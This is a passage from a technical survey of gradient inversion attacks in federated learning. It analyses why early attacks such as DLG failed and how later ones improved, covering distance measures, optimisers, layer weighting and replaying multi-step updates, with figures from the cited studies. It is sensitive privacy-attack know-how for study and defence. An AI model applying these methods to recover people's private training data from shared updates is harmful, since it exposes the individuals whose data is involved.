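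These numbers are realistic. Zhang and colleagues computed the eigenvalues for LeNet on MNIST and CIFAR-10 images and always found a few around 0.01, while the largest was at least 1. They then added noise of the same size along directions with different eigenvalues. On MNIST, the mean squared error of the reconstruction was nearly proportional to $1/\lambda$, as the formula predicts. On CIFAR-10, the errors departed from that curve, but it was still a lower limit.

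#### What the formula assumes

The formula requires that only one input minimises the matching loss and that $J^\top J$ is invertible, meaning it has no zero eigenvalues. It also requires second derivatives, which ReLU networks lack at their kinks. Zhang and colleagues defend the uniqueness assumption as a worst case, since the true image is always one of the minimisers and a perfect attacker might find it. This makes sense for estimating privacy risk, but it means the formula leaves out two possible causes of DLG's failures, a search that stops at the wrong image and several images that fit equally well.

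The matrix often can't be inverted in deep networks, so Zhang and colleagues add a constant to every eigenvalue before inverting, and tune it so that the predictions fit the measured errors. On LeNet with MNIST, constants from 1 to 10 worked and 0.1 did not. But adding 1 to an eigenvalue of 0.01 hides how small it was, and small eigenvalues are the main source of error according to the formula.

To avoid the matrix inversion, they also use a simpler lower bound, $\|J^\top\delta\| / \lambda_{\max}$, which divides by the largest eigenvalue only. This bound can make a badly conditioned problem look slightly easier than a well-conditioned one. For eigenvalues of 1 and 1, its typical value is about 1.4, which matches the full formula. For eigenvalues of 1 and 0.01, it is about 1, while the full formula gives about 10.

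#### Tests on ResNet-18

Zhang and colleagues tested the predictions on ResNet-18 by adding Gaussian noise of different strengths to the gradient, attacking it, and comparing the pixel error with the predicted one. On MNIST the lower bound followed the measured error well. The choice between DLG's squared distance and the objective of Geiping and colleagues made little difference. On CIFAR-10 the measured errors were relatively high, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that a stronger attack might do better. The predictions were more accurate for a linear model than for ResNet-18, as expected, because the formula treats the gradient as linear near the true image.

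These tests support the formula as a rough guide to how much noise protects a deep network. They are weaker evidence about why DLG failed, because Zhang and colleagues used Adam instead of L-BFGS and, on ResNet-18, also gave the attacker batch normalisation statistics. They repeated the test with noise along different directions, but the text and the caption contradict each other on which directions did more damage.

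They also compared four common ways of setting a LeNet's random starting weights, attacking the same ten images under each with the same noise on the gradient. Gradients leaked far more when the weights were drawn uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5 than under the Kaiming and Xavier schemes, which practitioners use because they help training. Geiping and colleagues list uniformly random weights among the conditions of the original DLG experiments, so Zhu and colleagues may have chosen weights that made the problem unusually well conditioned.

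### Did the early attacks fail because deep networks are nonlinear?

This explanation is common and sounds plausible, but it combines four claims:

1. In a deep network, the gradient is a nonlinear function of the image.
2. This makes the matching loss non-convex.
3. The early searches failed because the loss was non-convex.
4. Deeper networks are more nonlinear, so they are harder to invert.

Nonlinearity alone can't explain why DLG inverted the small sigmoid network almost perfectly but failed on a deep one. The gradients of both networks are nonlinear in the input, and so is the gradient of the hospital's linear model.

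Nonlinearity can make the matching objective non-convex, but only if the residual term in the curvature outweighs $J^\top J$. This happens in the one-unit network, and Valadi and colleagues have evidence that it also happens in large networks. They moved in a straight line from random noise to the true image and measured the objective along the way. A convex objective with its minimum at the true image could never rise along this line, but theirs rose on 52%, 36% and 47% of the steps for three object detectors in training mode. They measured the angle between gradients rather than the squared distance, but if the gradient were a linear function of the image, that angle could not rise along the line either.

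The attack also failed on the image classifiers ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-T, even though Valadi and colleagues found that a step towards the true image almost always reduced the objective more than any of ten random steps of the same length.

The evidence therefore only partly supports the claim that non-convexity stopped the early searches. Bad starting points did cause L-BFGS to fail, which is consistent with the claim. The jumps in slope also explain why its curvature estimates are poor on ReLU networks, but poor estimates can't fully explain the failures, because plain gradient descent makes no such estimates and did just as badly in Geiping and colleagues' comparison. Bad conditioning would slow gradient descent even on a convex problem.

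Valadi and colleagues tried to separate a bad starting point from other causes of failure by starting the search at the true image mixed with varying amounts of noise. If a bad start were the only problem, a search that began close to the image should find it. On Swin-T and SwinV2-T, the attack succeeded from any start. On ViT-B/16, MaxViT-T and ConvNeXt-T, the result was only about as good as the starting point, and they attribute much of any improvement to a term in the objective that smooths away noise. This suggests that the objective is nearly flat around the true image for these three models, either because of bad conditioning or because many inputs have similar gradients.

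Batch normalisation provides the best evidence that a specific nonlinearity matters. In training mode, the layer computes its mean and variance from the images the attacker wants. In inference mode, it uses stored averages, so it only multiplies by and adds constants. Valadi and colleagues could reconstruct images from a standard ResNet-18 and from the detector YOLOv8-nano in inference mode, but not in training mode. They attribute the difference to better conditioning in inference mode. However, a ResNet-18 that normalises before each convolution instead of after it was vulnerable even in training mode, and RetinaNet, another detector, resisted reconstruction in both modes. They present these results as patterns rather than proof of a cause.

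Nonlinearity does not necessarily remove the data from the gradient. *Data Reconstruction Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analyses two-layer networks with random weights, using an attack that involves no gradient matching. The attack's error is at most proportional to $B\sqrt{d/m}$, where $B$ is the batch size, $d$ the number of input values and $m$ the number of hidden units. With enough hidden units, the attacker can therefore recover the input accurately despite the nonlinear activation. This result may not extend to a ResNet, which is far more complex than a two-layer network.

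The claim about depth has the least support. Saturation gets worse with depth in sigmoid networks, but most deep networks use ReLU or similar units and have skip connections. Geiping and colleagues used a different distance and optimiser and found that reconstruction quality fell very little as ResNets got deeper. Du, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *SoK* that vulnerability depends strongly on the stage of training and on architectural details, including skip connections and the choice of ReLU.

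## When different inputs give the same gradient

An attack on the one-ReLU network can fail because the search gets stuck, even when the gradient determines the input. It can also fail because the true input is negative, in which case every negative guess fits the gradient equally well. This second failure is a problem of identifiability, meaning that more than one input could have produced the gradient.

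### Telling the two failures apart

A researcher who has the true image can compare its matching loss with the loss the search reached. If the gradient is exact, the true image's loss is zero, apart from rounding. If the search stops at a clearly higher loss, it missed a better match. If it reaches the same loss with a different image, the gradient can't distinguish the two.

A high final loss doesn't show that a better search would have succeeded, because a search can fail even when different inputs give the same gradient. Rounding can also hide a small difference in loss, as it did on YOLOv8-nano, and make a badly conditioned problem look like an unidentifiable one.

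Running a different method on the same gradient can also show whether the gradient determines the input. *R-GAP* (Zhu and Blaschko, 2020) compares two attacks on a LeNet with leaky ReLU units, which shrink negative values instead of removing them. DLG had a mean squared error of 0.052. The paper's own attack, which solves for one layer at a time, had an error of $1.5 \times 10^{-10}$, so the gradient did determine the image and DLG failed to find it.

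Researchers have often assumed that the gradient contains too little information to recover the input. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2021) argue in *Gradient Inversion with Generative Image Prior* that this is often true even when the gradient has far more entries than the image has pixels. Wang, Lee and Lei (2023) reply in *Reconstructing Training Data from Model Gradient, Provably* that attacks more likely fail because of the search for a matching input.

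### Counting equations

ResNet-50, a common 50-layer image classifier, takes a 224 × 224 colour image, which has 150,528 unknown values. Each weight's gradient entry gives one equation that the image must satisfy. The first layer has 9,408 weights (64 filters, each with 7 × 7 weights for each of three colour channels), so it gives one equation for every 16 unknowns. But the whole network has about 25.6 million weights, which give about 170 equations per unknown.

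The unknown values can outnumber the entries in the gradient, as with a batch of 256 images, which has 38.5 million unknowns. Participants may also share only part of the gradient, as in low-rank adaptation, which adjusts a large model by training a small set of added weights. According to *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026), this makes the reconstruction much more ambiguous.

Having more equations than unknowns doesn't guarantee a unique solution. For example, both 1 and −1 satisfy $x^2 = 1$, $x^4 = 1$ and $x^6 = 1$, and adding equations with higher even powers wouldn't rule out either one. Equations can also repeat each other, as $x + y = 3$ and $2x + 2y = 6$ do.

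The rank of the Jacobian at the true image is the number of independent directions in which the gradient responds to changes in the image. If the rank equals the number of pixel values, no other image in the immediate neighbourhood has the same gradient, although a distant one still might. Theorists often assume full rank, and therefore local uniqueness, as in the error bounds of *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025).

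### Where the information goes

**Shared weights.** A convolutional filter uses the same weights at every position, so its gradient sums the products of input and error over all positions. Suppose a filter has one weight, equal to 2, and slides over the values 3 and 1, and the error passed back to each position is 1. The gradient is 3 + 1 = 4, and the values 2 and 2 would give the same result. A fully connected layer has a separate weight for each product, so its gradient doesn't add them together. Chen and Campbell (2022), in *Analysing Training-Data Leakage from Gradients through Linear Systems and Gradient Matching*, conclude that a convolutional layer generally doesn't determine its input, and call the map from image to gradient "far from being injective". If an attacker can work out from later layers that the filter's outputs were 6 and 2, dividing by the weight gives 3 and 1.

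**Inactive ReLUs.** An inactive ReLU outputs zero whatever its negative input was, and passes no error back. In a fully connected layer, an attacker can still recover the whole input for a single example from one active unit. Geiping and colleagues proved that the gradient uniquely determines the input of a network that starts with fully connected layers, if at least one of them has a bias. The proof also requires the loss to have a nonzero derivative with respect to at least one output of each of those layers. Image classifiers rarely start with fully connected layers. In ResNet-50, the first layer has 802,816 outputs, and each one that ReLU sets to zero removes an equation. If half of them are zero, about 401,000 equations remain, well over the 150,528 unknowns.

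**Pooling and strides.** ResNet-50 next applies max pooling, which keeps the largest value in each 3 × 3 window and leaves 200,704 values. The output doesn't include the position each value came from, and because the windows overlap, several can keep the same value. The backward pass sends error only to the positions of the kept values, so the others contribute nothing to the first layer's gradient. Average pooling passes some error to every position, so every position can contribute to that gradient. It may also make the search easier because it is linear, while max pooling switches abruptly between positions.

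Strides also skip positions, but their effect depends on the filters. A 1 × 1 filter with a stride of 2 ignores three quarters of its input. The first layer of ResNet-50 also has a stride of 2, but its large filters overlap, and because there are 64 of them, the layer has over five times as many outputs as inputs.

Training shrinks the gradients of examples that the network classifies well. Geiping and colleagues point out that if a network fits several inputs so well that their gradients are all zero, an attacker cannot tell those inputs apart. They add that this rarely happens exactly, because training lasts for a limited time and uses random batches and altered copies of images. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient only approaches zero, so it still has a direction that an attacker can use unless rounding or noise obscures it. With hinge loss, the gradient is exactly zero once an example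 is classified with enough margin, so it contains nothing about the example.

**Shifted images.** Suppose a network pads its images circularly, so that the left edge continues from the right edge, and averages over all positions before classifying. Shifting the image then shifts every activation, but the sums over positions stay the same, and so does the gradient. Without strides, a 224 × 224 image has 50,176 such shifts. With a total stride of 32, as in a ResNet, only the 49 shifts by multiples of 32 pixels are guaranteed to leave the gradient unchanged. Geiping and colleagues built a translation-invariant network of this kind and found that the attacker could not locate the object, which came out in separate pieces. Most networks pad with zeros instead, which marks the borders, so shifted images no longer give the same gradient. Even so, in reconstructions from a trained ResNet-152, few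 objects kept their original position and some appeared twice. Losing an object's position protects little if the object is still recognisable. Geiping and colleagues attribute the misplaced and repeated objects to the altered copies of images used in training.

### Batches

All $N!$ orderings of a batch, 40,320 for eight images, give the same gradient. The attacker does not need to recover the order, since it is not private. Liu and colleagues therefore measure reconstruction error under the ordering that fits best.

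Adding patients' gradients together loses information about the individual patients. Suppose the hospital model has weights 1 and 2 and a bias of 0, and the gradient comes from two patients who both stayed 4 days. One has measurements 3 and 1, and the other has 1 and 2. The model predicts 5 days for each, so both errors are 1, and the gradients (3, 1, 1) and (1, 2, 1) add up to (4, 3, 2). A different pair of patients, one with measurements 2 and 1 and a stay of 3 days and the other with measurements 2 and 2 and a stay of 5 days, gives the same total.

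The hospital model has only three gradient entries, but a bigger linear model would not help the attacker. Wang and colleagues show that in a two-layer network with linear units, every gradient entry depends on the batch only through $\sum_i r_i x_i$, where $r_i$ is the error on example $i$. The attacker therefore learns only this weighted sum, however many hidden units the network has. With units that square their input, the attacker learns only $\sum_i r_i x_i x_i^\top$, a matrix that many different batches share. Nonlinearity makes the matching loss hard to minimise, but without enough of it the attacker can't recover the individual members of a batch from the gradient.

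### Rank analysis

Zhu and Blaschko turned the counting argument into a test for each layer. Their attack reconstructs the input to each layer in turn, starting from the last, so each layer needs enough equations of its own. They count three kinds:

- *Gradient constraints*, one per weight, which come from the observed gradient.
- *Weight constraints*, one per output. The weights times the input must equal the layer's outputs, which the attacker has already reconstructed.
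- *Virtual constraints*, which come from earlier layers. If an earlier layer turns 100 values into 150, then 100 of the outputs fix the other 50.

The rank analysis index of layer $i$ is the number of unknowns minus the number of constraints:

$$\text{RA}_i = |x_i| - |W_i| - |z_i| - |V_i|$$

Here $x_i$ is the layer's input, $W_i$ its weights, $z_i$ its outputs and $V_i$ the virtual constraints. The largest index in the network sets its overall risk. A positive index rules out full recovery, and a negative one allows it if the constraints are independent. Zhu and Blaschko compared the index with the reconstruction error for five small networks on CIFAR-10:

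| Largest index | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| −484 | 0.000000004 |
| −208 | 0.00027 |
| 316 | 0.013 |
| 405 | 0.056 |
| 405 | 0.063 |

They consider an error of about 0.0001 or less invisible to the eye. Larger networks still resisted the attack if a layer near the input lacked constraints, so they conclude that architecture matters more than the number of weights.

They also tried cutting single skip connections from a ResNet-18. Cutting the one in the third block raised the index substantially and nearly tripled the reconstruction error, while cutting the one in the eighth block had little effect on either. Neither cut reduced the classifier's accuracy. But on ResNet-101 the index was about −14,000, which allows full recovery, and the error was 0.96. Variants with the same index had errors of 1.3 and 1.8. The index is therefore more useful for ruling out recovery than for predicting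 it, and Zhu and Blaschko describe it as an upper bound on the risk.

The analysis assumes a single image, a two-class problem, activations that the attacker can invert, and no pooling. Practical classifiers break most of these assumptions. For ResNet-50's first layer, the formula gives 150,528 − 9,408 − 802,816 = −661,696 even without virtual constraints. This suggests that the image is easy to recover only if the attacker already has all 802,816 outputs, and ReLU and max pooling remove many of them. The formula also counts repeated equations as new ones. Chen and Campbell replaced the number of equations with their rank and weighted each layer by its position, but they tested this only on networks with two to four convolutional layers and no pooling.

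#### Twin images

Zhu and Blaschko also found different images with exactly the same gradient, which they call twin data. This can happen in a two-class network with ReLU units and no biases, where $\mu$ is the score for the correct answer. With the usual logistic loss, the derivative of the loss with respect to $\mu$ is $-1/(1 + e^{\mu})$. Each layer's gradient is proportional to its input activations times that derivative. Dividing every pixel value by five also divides every activation and $\mu$ by five, and the same units stay active. If $\mu$ is 2.51 for the original image, the derivative is −0.075. For the scaled image, $\mu$ is 0.5 and the derivative is −0.378, five times as large. The two changes cancel, so both images have the same gradient in every layer.

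When Zhu and Blaschko started DLG near the dimmer twin, it converged to that twin. They suggest that random starting points also tend to lie closer to that twin, which would help explain why DLG is so sensitive to where it starts.

Twins are weak evidence that gradients carry too little information, though Jeon and colleagues cite them for this. The twin is a dimmer copy of the same image, so recovering it reveals the same content. A bias in the last layer would distinguish the two, because the bias's gradient equals the loss derivative, up to sign. With more than two classes, a single scale factor would have to offset the change in every class's derivative at once, which is generally impossible.

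### Neurons that respond to one example

Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Security Boundary of Data Reconstruction via Neuron Exclusivity Analysis*, give conditions for recovering a whole batch from the gradient of a fully connected ReLU network. They call a neuron exclusively activated if only one example in the batch activates it. Their attack works if every example has at least two such neurons in the last ReLU layer and at least one in each earlier ReLU layer.

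Each example needs two exclusive neurons because the attacker identifies them by finding a match. At an exclusive neuron, the last layer's gradient comes from a single example, so dividing the entry for class 2 by the entry for class 1 cancels the neuron's activation and leaves a ratio that depends only on that example's errors. Two neurons exclusive to the same example therefore have the same ratio. If the ratios at five neurons are 0.5, 0.5, 1.3, −2 and −2, the first two neurons belong to one example, the last two belong to another, and the middle one is shared. The attacker then works backwards through the network. The gradient of the weights leading into an exclusive neuron comes from one example, so its non-zero entries show which neurons that example switched on in the layer below. Once the attacker knows all the on-off patterns, the remaining equations for the inputs are linear.

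Pan and colleagues prove that this recovers the labels exactly and the inputs with a bounded error, provided the gradient is not too sparse for the size of the batch and the input. The bound is looser for sparser gradients, larger batches and narrower layers.

Whether a batch meets the condition depends heavily on its size. Suppose each neuron is on for half of all images, independently. With eight images, one neuron in 32 is exclusive, so a layer of 512 neurons has 16, or two per image on average. With 32 images, fewer than one neuron in 100 million is exclusive. Real activations are not independent, so these numbers are only a guide.

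Pan and colleagues also prove that infinitely many batches have the same gradient when three conditions hold: the first hidden layer has fewer neurons than the input has values, the batch has more examples than that layer has neurons, and every example activates the same neurons, so none is exclusive. With eight images and a first layer of seven neurons, they altered almost every image until it was unrecognisable while changing the gradient by only about $10^{-8}$. They found that these conditions rarely occur together naturally, because the examples in a batch rarely all activate the same neurons. As a defence, they propose removing the first ReLU, which forces this to happen whenever the batch has more examples than the first layer has neurons. Removing it had almost no effect on accuracy.

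Neither theorem covers batches that fall between the two conditions, or convolutional layers. In a convolutional layer the gradient is summed over positions, so you can no longer tell from a non-zero entry which unit was on. Pan and colleagues can still apply their attack to the fully connected layers at the end of some image classifiers, but they then have to search for an image that produces the recovered features. *SPEAR++* (2025) gives a related result for batches, which also relies on the zeros ReLU creates. It requires that the batch be no larger than either the layer's input size or its output size, and that the inputs and errors each be linearly independent across the batch.

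### A proof that the gradient can be enough

The theorem of Wang and colleagues doesn't need exclusive neurons. It concerns a two-layer network with $m$ hidden units, trained on squared error. The output weights all equal $1/m$, and each unit's input weights $w_j$ are random draws from a normal distribution. With $\sigma$ for the activation function, the gradient of the loss with respect to output weight $j$ is, up to a constant factor,

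$$g_j = \sum_{i=1}^{B} r_i\, \sigma(w_j \cdot x_i)$$

Each hidden unit therefore gives the attacker one random measurement of the whole batch. Because the attacker knows the weights, they can multiply each measurement by a suitable polynomial in $w_j$ and average over the units. For a wide network, the average is close to $\sum_i c_i\, x_i \otimes x_i \otimes x_i$, a three-dimensional array in which each example contributes the products of its values taken three at a time, scaled by a constant $c_i$. If the examples are linearly independent, this array has only one decomposition of this form, so the attacker can separate them, whereas a sum of vectors or of matrices $x_i x_i^\top$ can be split up in many ways. For ReLU units, whose third-order term averages to zero, Wang and colleagues use the fourth-order term.

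With $d$ input values per example, the root-mean-square error of the reconstruction is at most about

$$\frac{1}{\min(|\nu|, |\lambda|)\,\pi_{\min}^2} \sqrt{\frac{d}{m}}$$

The constants $\nu$ and $\lambda$ depend on the activation function and are zero for linear units. The number $\pi_{\min}$ measures how far the examples are from being linearly dependent, so near-duplicates in a batch make the bound much looser. The formula leaves out logarithmic factors and powers of the batch size.

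The main assumptions are inputs scaled to length 1, labels of 1 or −1, a batch no larger than roughly $d^{1/4}$, and a width $m$ of at least order $d$. For a 224 × 224 image, $d^{1/4}$ is about 20, which is a realistic batch size. The required width is unrealistic, because with $m = d = 150{,}528$ the first layer would have about 23 billion weights, almost 900 times as many as all of ResNet-50. The weights are also assumed to be random, which is plausible only before training. For deeper networks, Wang and colleagues set most layers to copy their input forward unchanged, which an honest-but-curious server could not do. They leave convolutional layers to future work.

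They conclude that attacks are more likely to fail because of the search than because the gradient lacks information. They note that gradient matching is NP-complete even for a single example, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Their theorem refutes the claim that a gradient is never enough to recover the input without prior knowledge, but it doesn't show that the gradient of a trained ResNet is enough, because ResNets meet almost none of the theorem's conditions.

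Liu and colleagues also proved a lower bound on the error of all attacks, to go with the upper bound for their own. If the gradient of a two-layer network with random weights contains Gaussian noise of standard deviation $s$, no method can guarantee a worst-case error below the order of $s\sqrt{d/m}$. Both bounds are proportional to $1/\sqrt{m}$, so quadrupling the width $m$ halves them. The lower bound is zero without noise, so it is not evidence that an exact gradient hides the data in these networks.

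## Changing the distance, the optimiser and the model of the update

DLG can fail to find an image even when the gradient determines it, so a better search should fix some of its failures. Later attacks changed the distance measure and the optimiser. They also dropped DLG's assumption that the participant sends a single gradient, because in federated averaging the server receives the combined result of many training steps.

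### Matching the direction of the gradient

Geiping and colleagues replaced the squared distance with a measure of the angle between the two gradients. With the label already known, their attack looks for

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x \in [0,1]^n}\; 1 - \frac{\langle g(x),\, g^* \rangle}{\|g(x)\|\,\|g^*\|} + \alpha\,\text{TV}(x)$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The last term, total variation, penalises noisy images by adding up the differences between neighbouring pixels, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The search also keeps all $n$ pixel values between 0 and 1.

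Later attacks change the distance because a gradient's length mostly reflects how well the network already fits the example. Its direction, which shows how a training step on that example would change the network's predictions, depends much more on what the example contains.

The hospital model shows the difference. Suppose the patient with measurements 3 and 1 stayed 4.9 days, so the error is only 0.1 and the gradient is (0.3, 0.1, 0.1). This is a tenth as long as the earlier gradient of (3, 1, 1) but has the same direction. An attacker who knows the length of stay compares two guesses:

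| Guessed measurements | Gradient | Squared distance | One minus cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1 and 1 | (0.62, 0.2, 0.2) | 0.12 | 0.00008 |
| 1 and 2 | (0.1, 0.2, 0.1) | 0.05 | 0.26 |

The first guess is almost right, but its error is 0.2 instead of 0.1, so its gradient is twice as long as it should be. The squared distance is therefore lower for the second guess, even though that guess describes a quite different patient. The cosine measure ranks the two guesses correctly. It ignores the gradient's length, but that is only one number, and an image classifier's gradient has millions.

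Geiping and colleagues borrowed an idea for the optimiser from work on adversarial examples, images altered slightly to make a classifier fail. They computed the derivative of the objective with respect to each pixel, kept only its sign, and passed the signs to Adam. A pixel with a tiny derivative then counts as much as one with a large one, which helps when some parts of the image barely affect the gradient. Adam averages the signs over recent steps, so pixels can still settle on precise values.

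Each iteration costs about twice as much as an ordinary training step. Geiping and colleagues allowed up to 24,000 iterations, although they found that a few hundred can be enough with larger steps. Restarting from new noise improves the results moderately, but they ran their own attack only once per image in the main comparison, without the repeated attempts they gave L-BFGS. The scores are averages over the same 100 CIFAR-10 images as before:

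| Network | Weights | Cosine attack | Change from squared distance with L-BFGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small sigmoid network | Untrained | 18.00 dB | −28.25 dB |
| Small sigmoid network | Trained | 18.08 dB | +4.84 dB |
| ResNet20-4 | Untrained | 19.83 dB | +9.54 dB |
| ResNet20-4 | Trained | 13.95 dB | +7.05 dB |

The cosine attack does much worse than L-BFGS on the small untrained network, where L-BFGS produced near-perfect copies. That network is smooth, so L-BFGS can estimate its curvature accurately, while Adam makes no such estimate. The total-variation penalty, weighted at 0.01 on this network, may also have lowered the cosine attack's score, because any such penalty shifts the minimum of the objective away from the true image.

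The total variation penalty had zero weight on the untrained ResNet, so it contributed nothing to the 9.5 dB gain. Apart from the label, the attacker's only outside knowledge was the range of valid pixel values. DLG had therefore failed to recover a good deal of the information available in that gradient. The trained ResNet is still difficult to invert, because at 13.95 dB the typical pixel is off by about 20% of the pixel range.

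### Which change mattered most

Geiping and colleagues then removed one part of the attack at a time, using a trained ResNet-18 and ten CIFAR-10 images:

| Version of the attack | Mean PSNR | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 20.12 dB | 1.02 dB |
| Without total variation | 19.96 dB | 0.75 dB |
| Squared distance instead of cosine | 15.13 dB | 0.70 dB |
| L-BFGS instead of Adam | 5.13 dB | 0.50 dB |

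Changing the optimiser made the largest difference, about 15 dB, followed by changing the distance, at 5 dB. Total variation made no measurable difference here. Geiping and colleagues describe the gain from using signs as minor.

This ablation, on a trained ResNet-18, is easier to interpret than their earlier one on an untrained convolutional network, because the figures are plainly scores and the gap between the optimisers is large. The earlier ablation gave 19.36 dB for the full attack and −2.40 dB for L-BFGS. Two images with pixel values between 0 and 1 have a mean squared error of at most 1, so their PSNR cannot be negative. Either the pixels left the valid range, or the negative figures are changes from the full attack's score. If they are changes, L-BFGS scored about 17 dB, and the gap between the optimisers on that network is 2.4 dB instead of 22 dB.

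In *AGIC*, Xu, Hong and colleagues (2023) compared the squared and cosine distances, using Adam for both, on an untrained ResNet20-4 and single CIFAR-10 images. The squared distance gave 19.91 dB and the cosine 20.67 dB, so most of the improvement over DLG on untrained networks seems to come from Adam. The larger gap on the trained ResNet-18 fits Geiping and colleagues' argument, since training shortens the gradients of most images and makes their lengths less informative.

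### Depth and width

An experiment by Geiping and colleagues gives little evidence that depth itself makes a gradient hard to invert. They attacked ResNets of three depths on the first ten CIFAR-10 images. The average PSNR was 22.04 dB for ResNet-18, 21.59 dB for ResNet-34 and 20.98 dB for ResNet-50. PSNR fell by about 1 dB with nearly three times as many layers, which could easily be chance with ten images and a standard deviation of 4.5 to 5.9 dB within each architecture.

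This is good evidence that depth alone did not stop the early attacks on ResNets. It is weaker evidence about deep networks in general, because every ResNet has skip connections, which give the signal a short path through the layers. ResNet-50 also has more channels than ResNet-34 in most of its layers, and extra channels help the attacker, so they may offset some of the difficulty that depth adds.

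Geiping and colleagues varied the width of ResNet-18 and found that average PSNR rose from 19.02 dB with a base width of 16 channels to 22.04 dB with 64 and 22.94 dB with 128. A wider network gives the attacker more equations for the same image. The standard deviation also rose, from 2.8 to 6.8 dB, so an attacker gains more on a wide network from restarting the search and keeping the best result.

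The attack also produced recognisable ImageNet photographs from a trained ResNet-152, although the results varied a lot between images. A picture of two tenches came out clearly, while one of a black swan leaked almost nothing. Some details came from the network's training instead of the photograph, and an attacker who sees only the reconstruction can't tell which details are real. A capercaillie, for example, had bluer feathers in the reconstruction than in the original. With a trained ResNet-18, the attack didn't recover the writing on an ambulance or the number of petals on a flower.

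Averaging the gradient over many images did not hide all of them. Geiping and colleagues inverted the average gradient of 100 CIFAR-100 images on a wide 32-layer ResNet. Most reconstructions were unrecognisable, but in a few the object was easy to identify. The random starting point partly determined which images came out well.

### Weighting the layers

A single cosine over the whole gradient is dominated by the layers with the largest entries. Xu and colleagues gave each layer $l$ a weight $\alpha_l$ instead:

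$$1 - \frac{\sum_l \alpha_l\, \langle g_l(x),\, g^*_l \rangle}{\sqrt{\sum_l \alpha_l \|g_l(x)\|^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_l \alpha_l \|g^*_l\|^2}}$$

The weights rise linearly from 1 at the first convolutional layer to $\beta$ at the last, and each fully connected layer gets their average. In ReLU networks, the attack also divides each convolutional layer's weight by the fraction of its gradient entries that are nonzero, so the weight doubles if half the entries are zero. Xu and colleagues reason that a search can match zeros too easily for them to reveal much about the image.

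They chose the rising line by experiment, on batches of four CIFAR-10 images and an untrained ResNet20-4. Equal weights gave a PSNR of 14.84 dB, weights that doubled from first layer to last gave 15.60 dB, and weights that halved gave 14.35 dB. A steeper line worked better, and they settled on $\beta = 50$ for untrained networks. The correction for zeros added at most 2% to the PSNR.

| Images (untrained network) | Batch size | Equal weights | Layer weights |
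|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet20-4) | 1 | 20.67 dB | 31.34 dB |
| CIFAR-10 (ResNet20-4) | 4 | 14.42 dB | 17.18 dB |
| ImageNet (ResNet-50) | 1 | 12.83 dB | 15.57 dB |
| ImageNet (ResNet-50) | 4 | 11.64 dB | 12.84 dB |

At 31 dB, the CIFAR-10 reconstructions look almost identical to the originals. The gain of nearly 11 dB shows that a poor objective had limited the attack on this network far more than a lack of information, because layer weights can't add information. An image whose gradient matches exactly has a distance of zero for any positive weights. The weights change only the shape of the objective between the starting noise and the answer. They stretch some rows of the Jacobian and shrink others, which can make a badly conditioned problem easier to solve.

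After five or ten epochs of training, the gain was smaller and the best $\beta$ was lower, and Xu and colleagues used $\beta = 2$ for trained networks. On a trained ResNet-50, in a test with several training steps, their full method scored 10.70 dB on ImageNet images and the attack of Geiping and colleagues scored 10.59 dB, both no better than a flat grey square would score.

### Updates made of several steps

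In federated averaging, a participant with $N$ images and a batch size of $B$ takes about $N/B$ training steps per epoch. A participant that trains on 50 images for 20 epochs in batches of 10 takes 100 steps and sends only the final weights. The server can subtract the weights it sent out to get the total change, but it doesn't see the gradients of individual steps.

The simplest approach treats the total change as one gradient at the starting weights. This is slightly wrong even in the hospital model. Take the two patients from the batch example, with measurements (3, 1) and (1, 2) and a summed gradient of (4, 3, 2). Subtracting a twentieth of this gradient from the weights lowers the patients' errors from 1 to 0.15 and 0.4, so the next gradient is (0.85, 0.95, 0.55). The two gradients add up to (4.85, 3.95, 2.55), which points in a slightly different direction from (4, 3, 2). The cosine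 distance between this total and the true patients' gradient at the starting weights is therefore 0.0007 instead of zero, and the search may settle on other patients that fit the total better.

The mismatch grows with the number of steps and the learning rate. Xu and colleagues accept it and treat all the mini-batches as one large batch. They tested this at a learning rate of 0.0001, which hardly changes the weights, and advise against the method at 0.01. With eight local steps, each attack took 6.7 minutes, compared with 33.2 minutes for an attack that simulates the steps.

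They also exploit participants' repeated training on the same images. Their attack makes a rough reconstruction from each update, pairs up the reconstructions that look alike, and then searches for one image that fits both updates. For single CIFAR-100 images, using the gradients from two epochs gave a PSNR of 21.46 dB, compared with 20.38 dB from the first epoch's gradient alone and 19.09 dB from the second's. The pairing was right for about 98% of single images but only about 70% of images in batches of four.

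### Replaying the participant's training

A more exact approach is unrolling. The attacker starts from the weights the server sent out, trains on the dummy images for the same number of steps, and compares the resulting weight change with the real one. For $T$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, the dummy weights follow

$$\tilde\theta_{t+1} = \tilde\theta_t - \eta\, \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\tilde\theta_t}(\tilde{x}, y), \qquad \tilde\theta_0 = \theta_0$$

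and the search changes $\tilde{x}$ until $\tilde\theta_T - \theta_0$ matches the observed change. For the true images, training order and settings, the match is exact.

Geiping and colleagues used unrolling with their cosine objective on an untrained convolutional network. With one image and a learning rate of 0.0001, their example scored 19.77 dB after one step and 19.39 dB after 100. The attack failed after five steps at a learning rate of 0.1, scoring 4.96 dB, but training diverges at that rate, so no real participant would use it. With eight images in a single batch, the score was 16.49 dB after one epoch and 16.58 dB after five. Splitting the eight images into batches of two lowered the score to 14.66 dB.

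Unrolling takes more time and memory as the number of steps grows, because the attacker has to differentiate through every simulated step and keep the intermediate results in memory. In *Surrogate Model Extension (SME)*, Zhu, Yao and Blaschko (2023) ran an unrolling attack by Dimitrov and colleagues 100 times on CIFAR-100 updates of 100 steps, which took 67.6 hours and 29.9 GB of memory. Their own attack took 1.6 hours and 2.8 GB, although it ran 2.5 times as many iterations. For 250 steps, unrolling would have needed 102 GB, more than they had. Unrolling also requires the attacker to know the learning rate, batch size and number of epochs.

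### A gradient from somewhere along the way

The surrogate method of Zhu, Yao and Blaschko avoids the simulation. It compares the total weight change with one gradient, which it computes at a point between the first and last weights:

$$\hat\theta = \alpha\,\theta_0 + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_T, \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1$$

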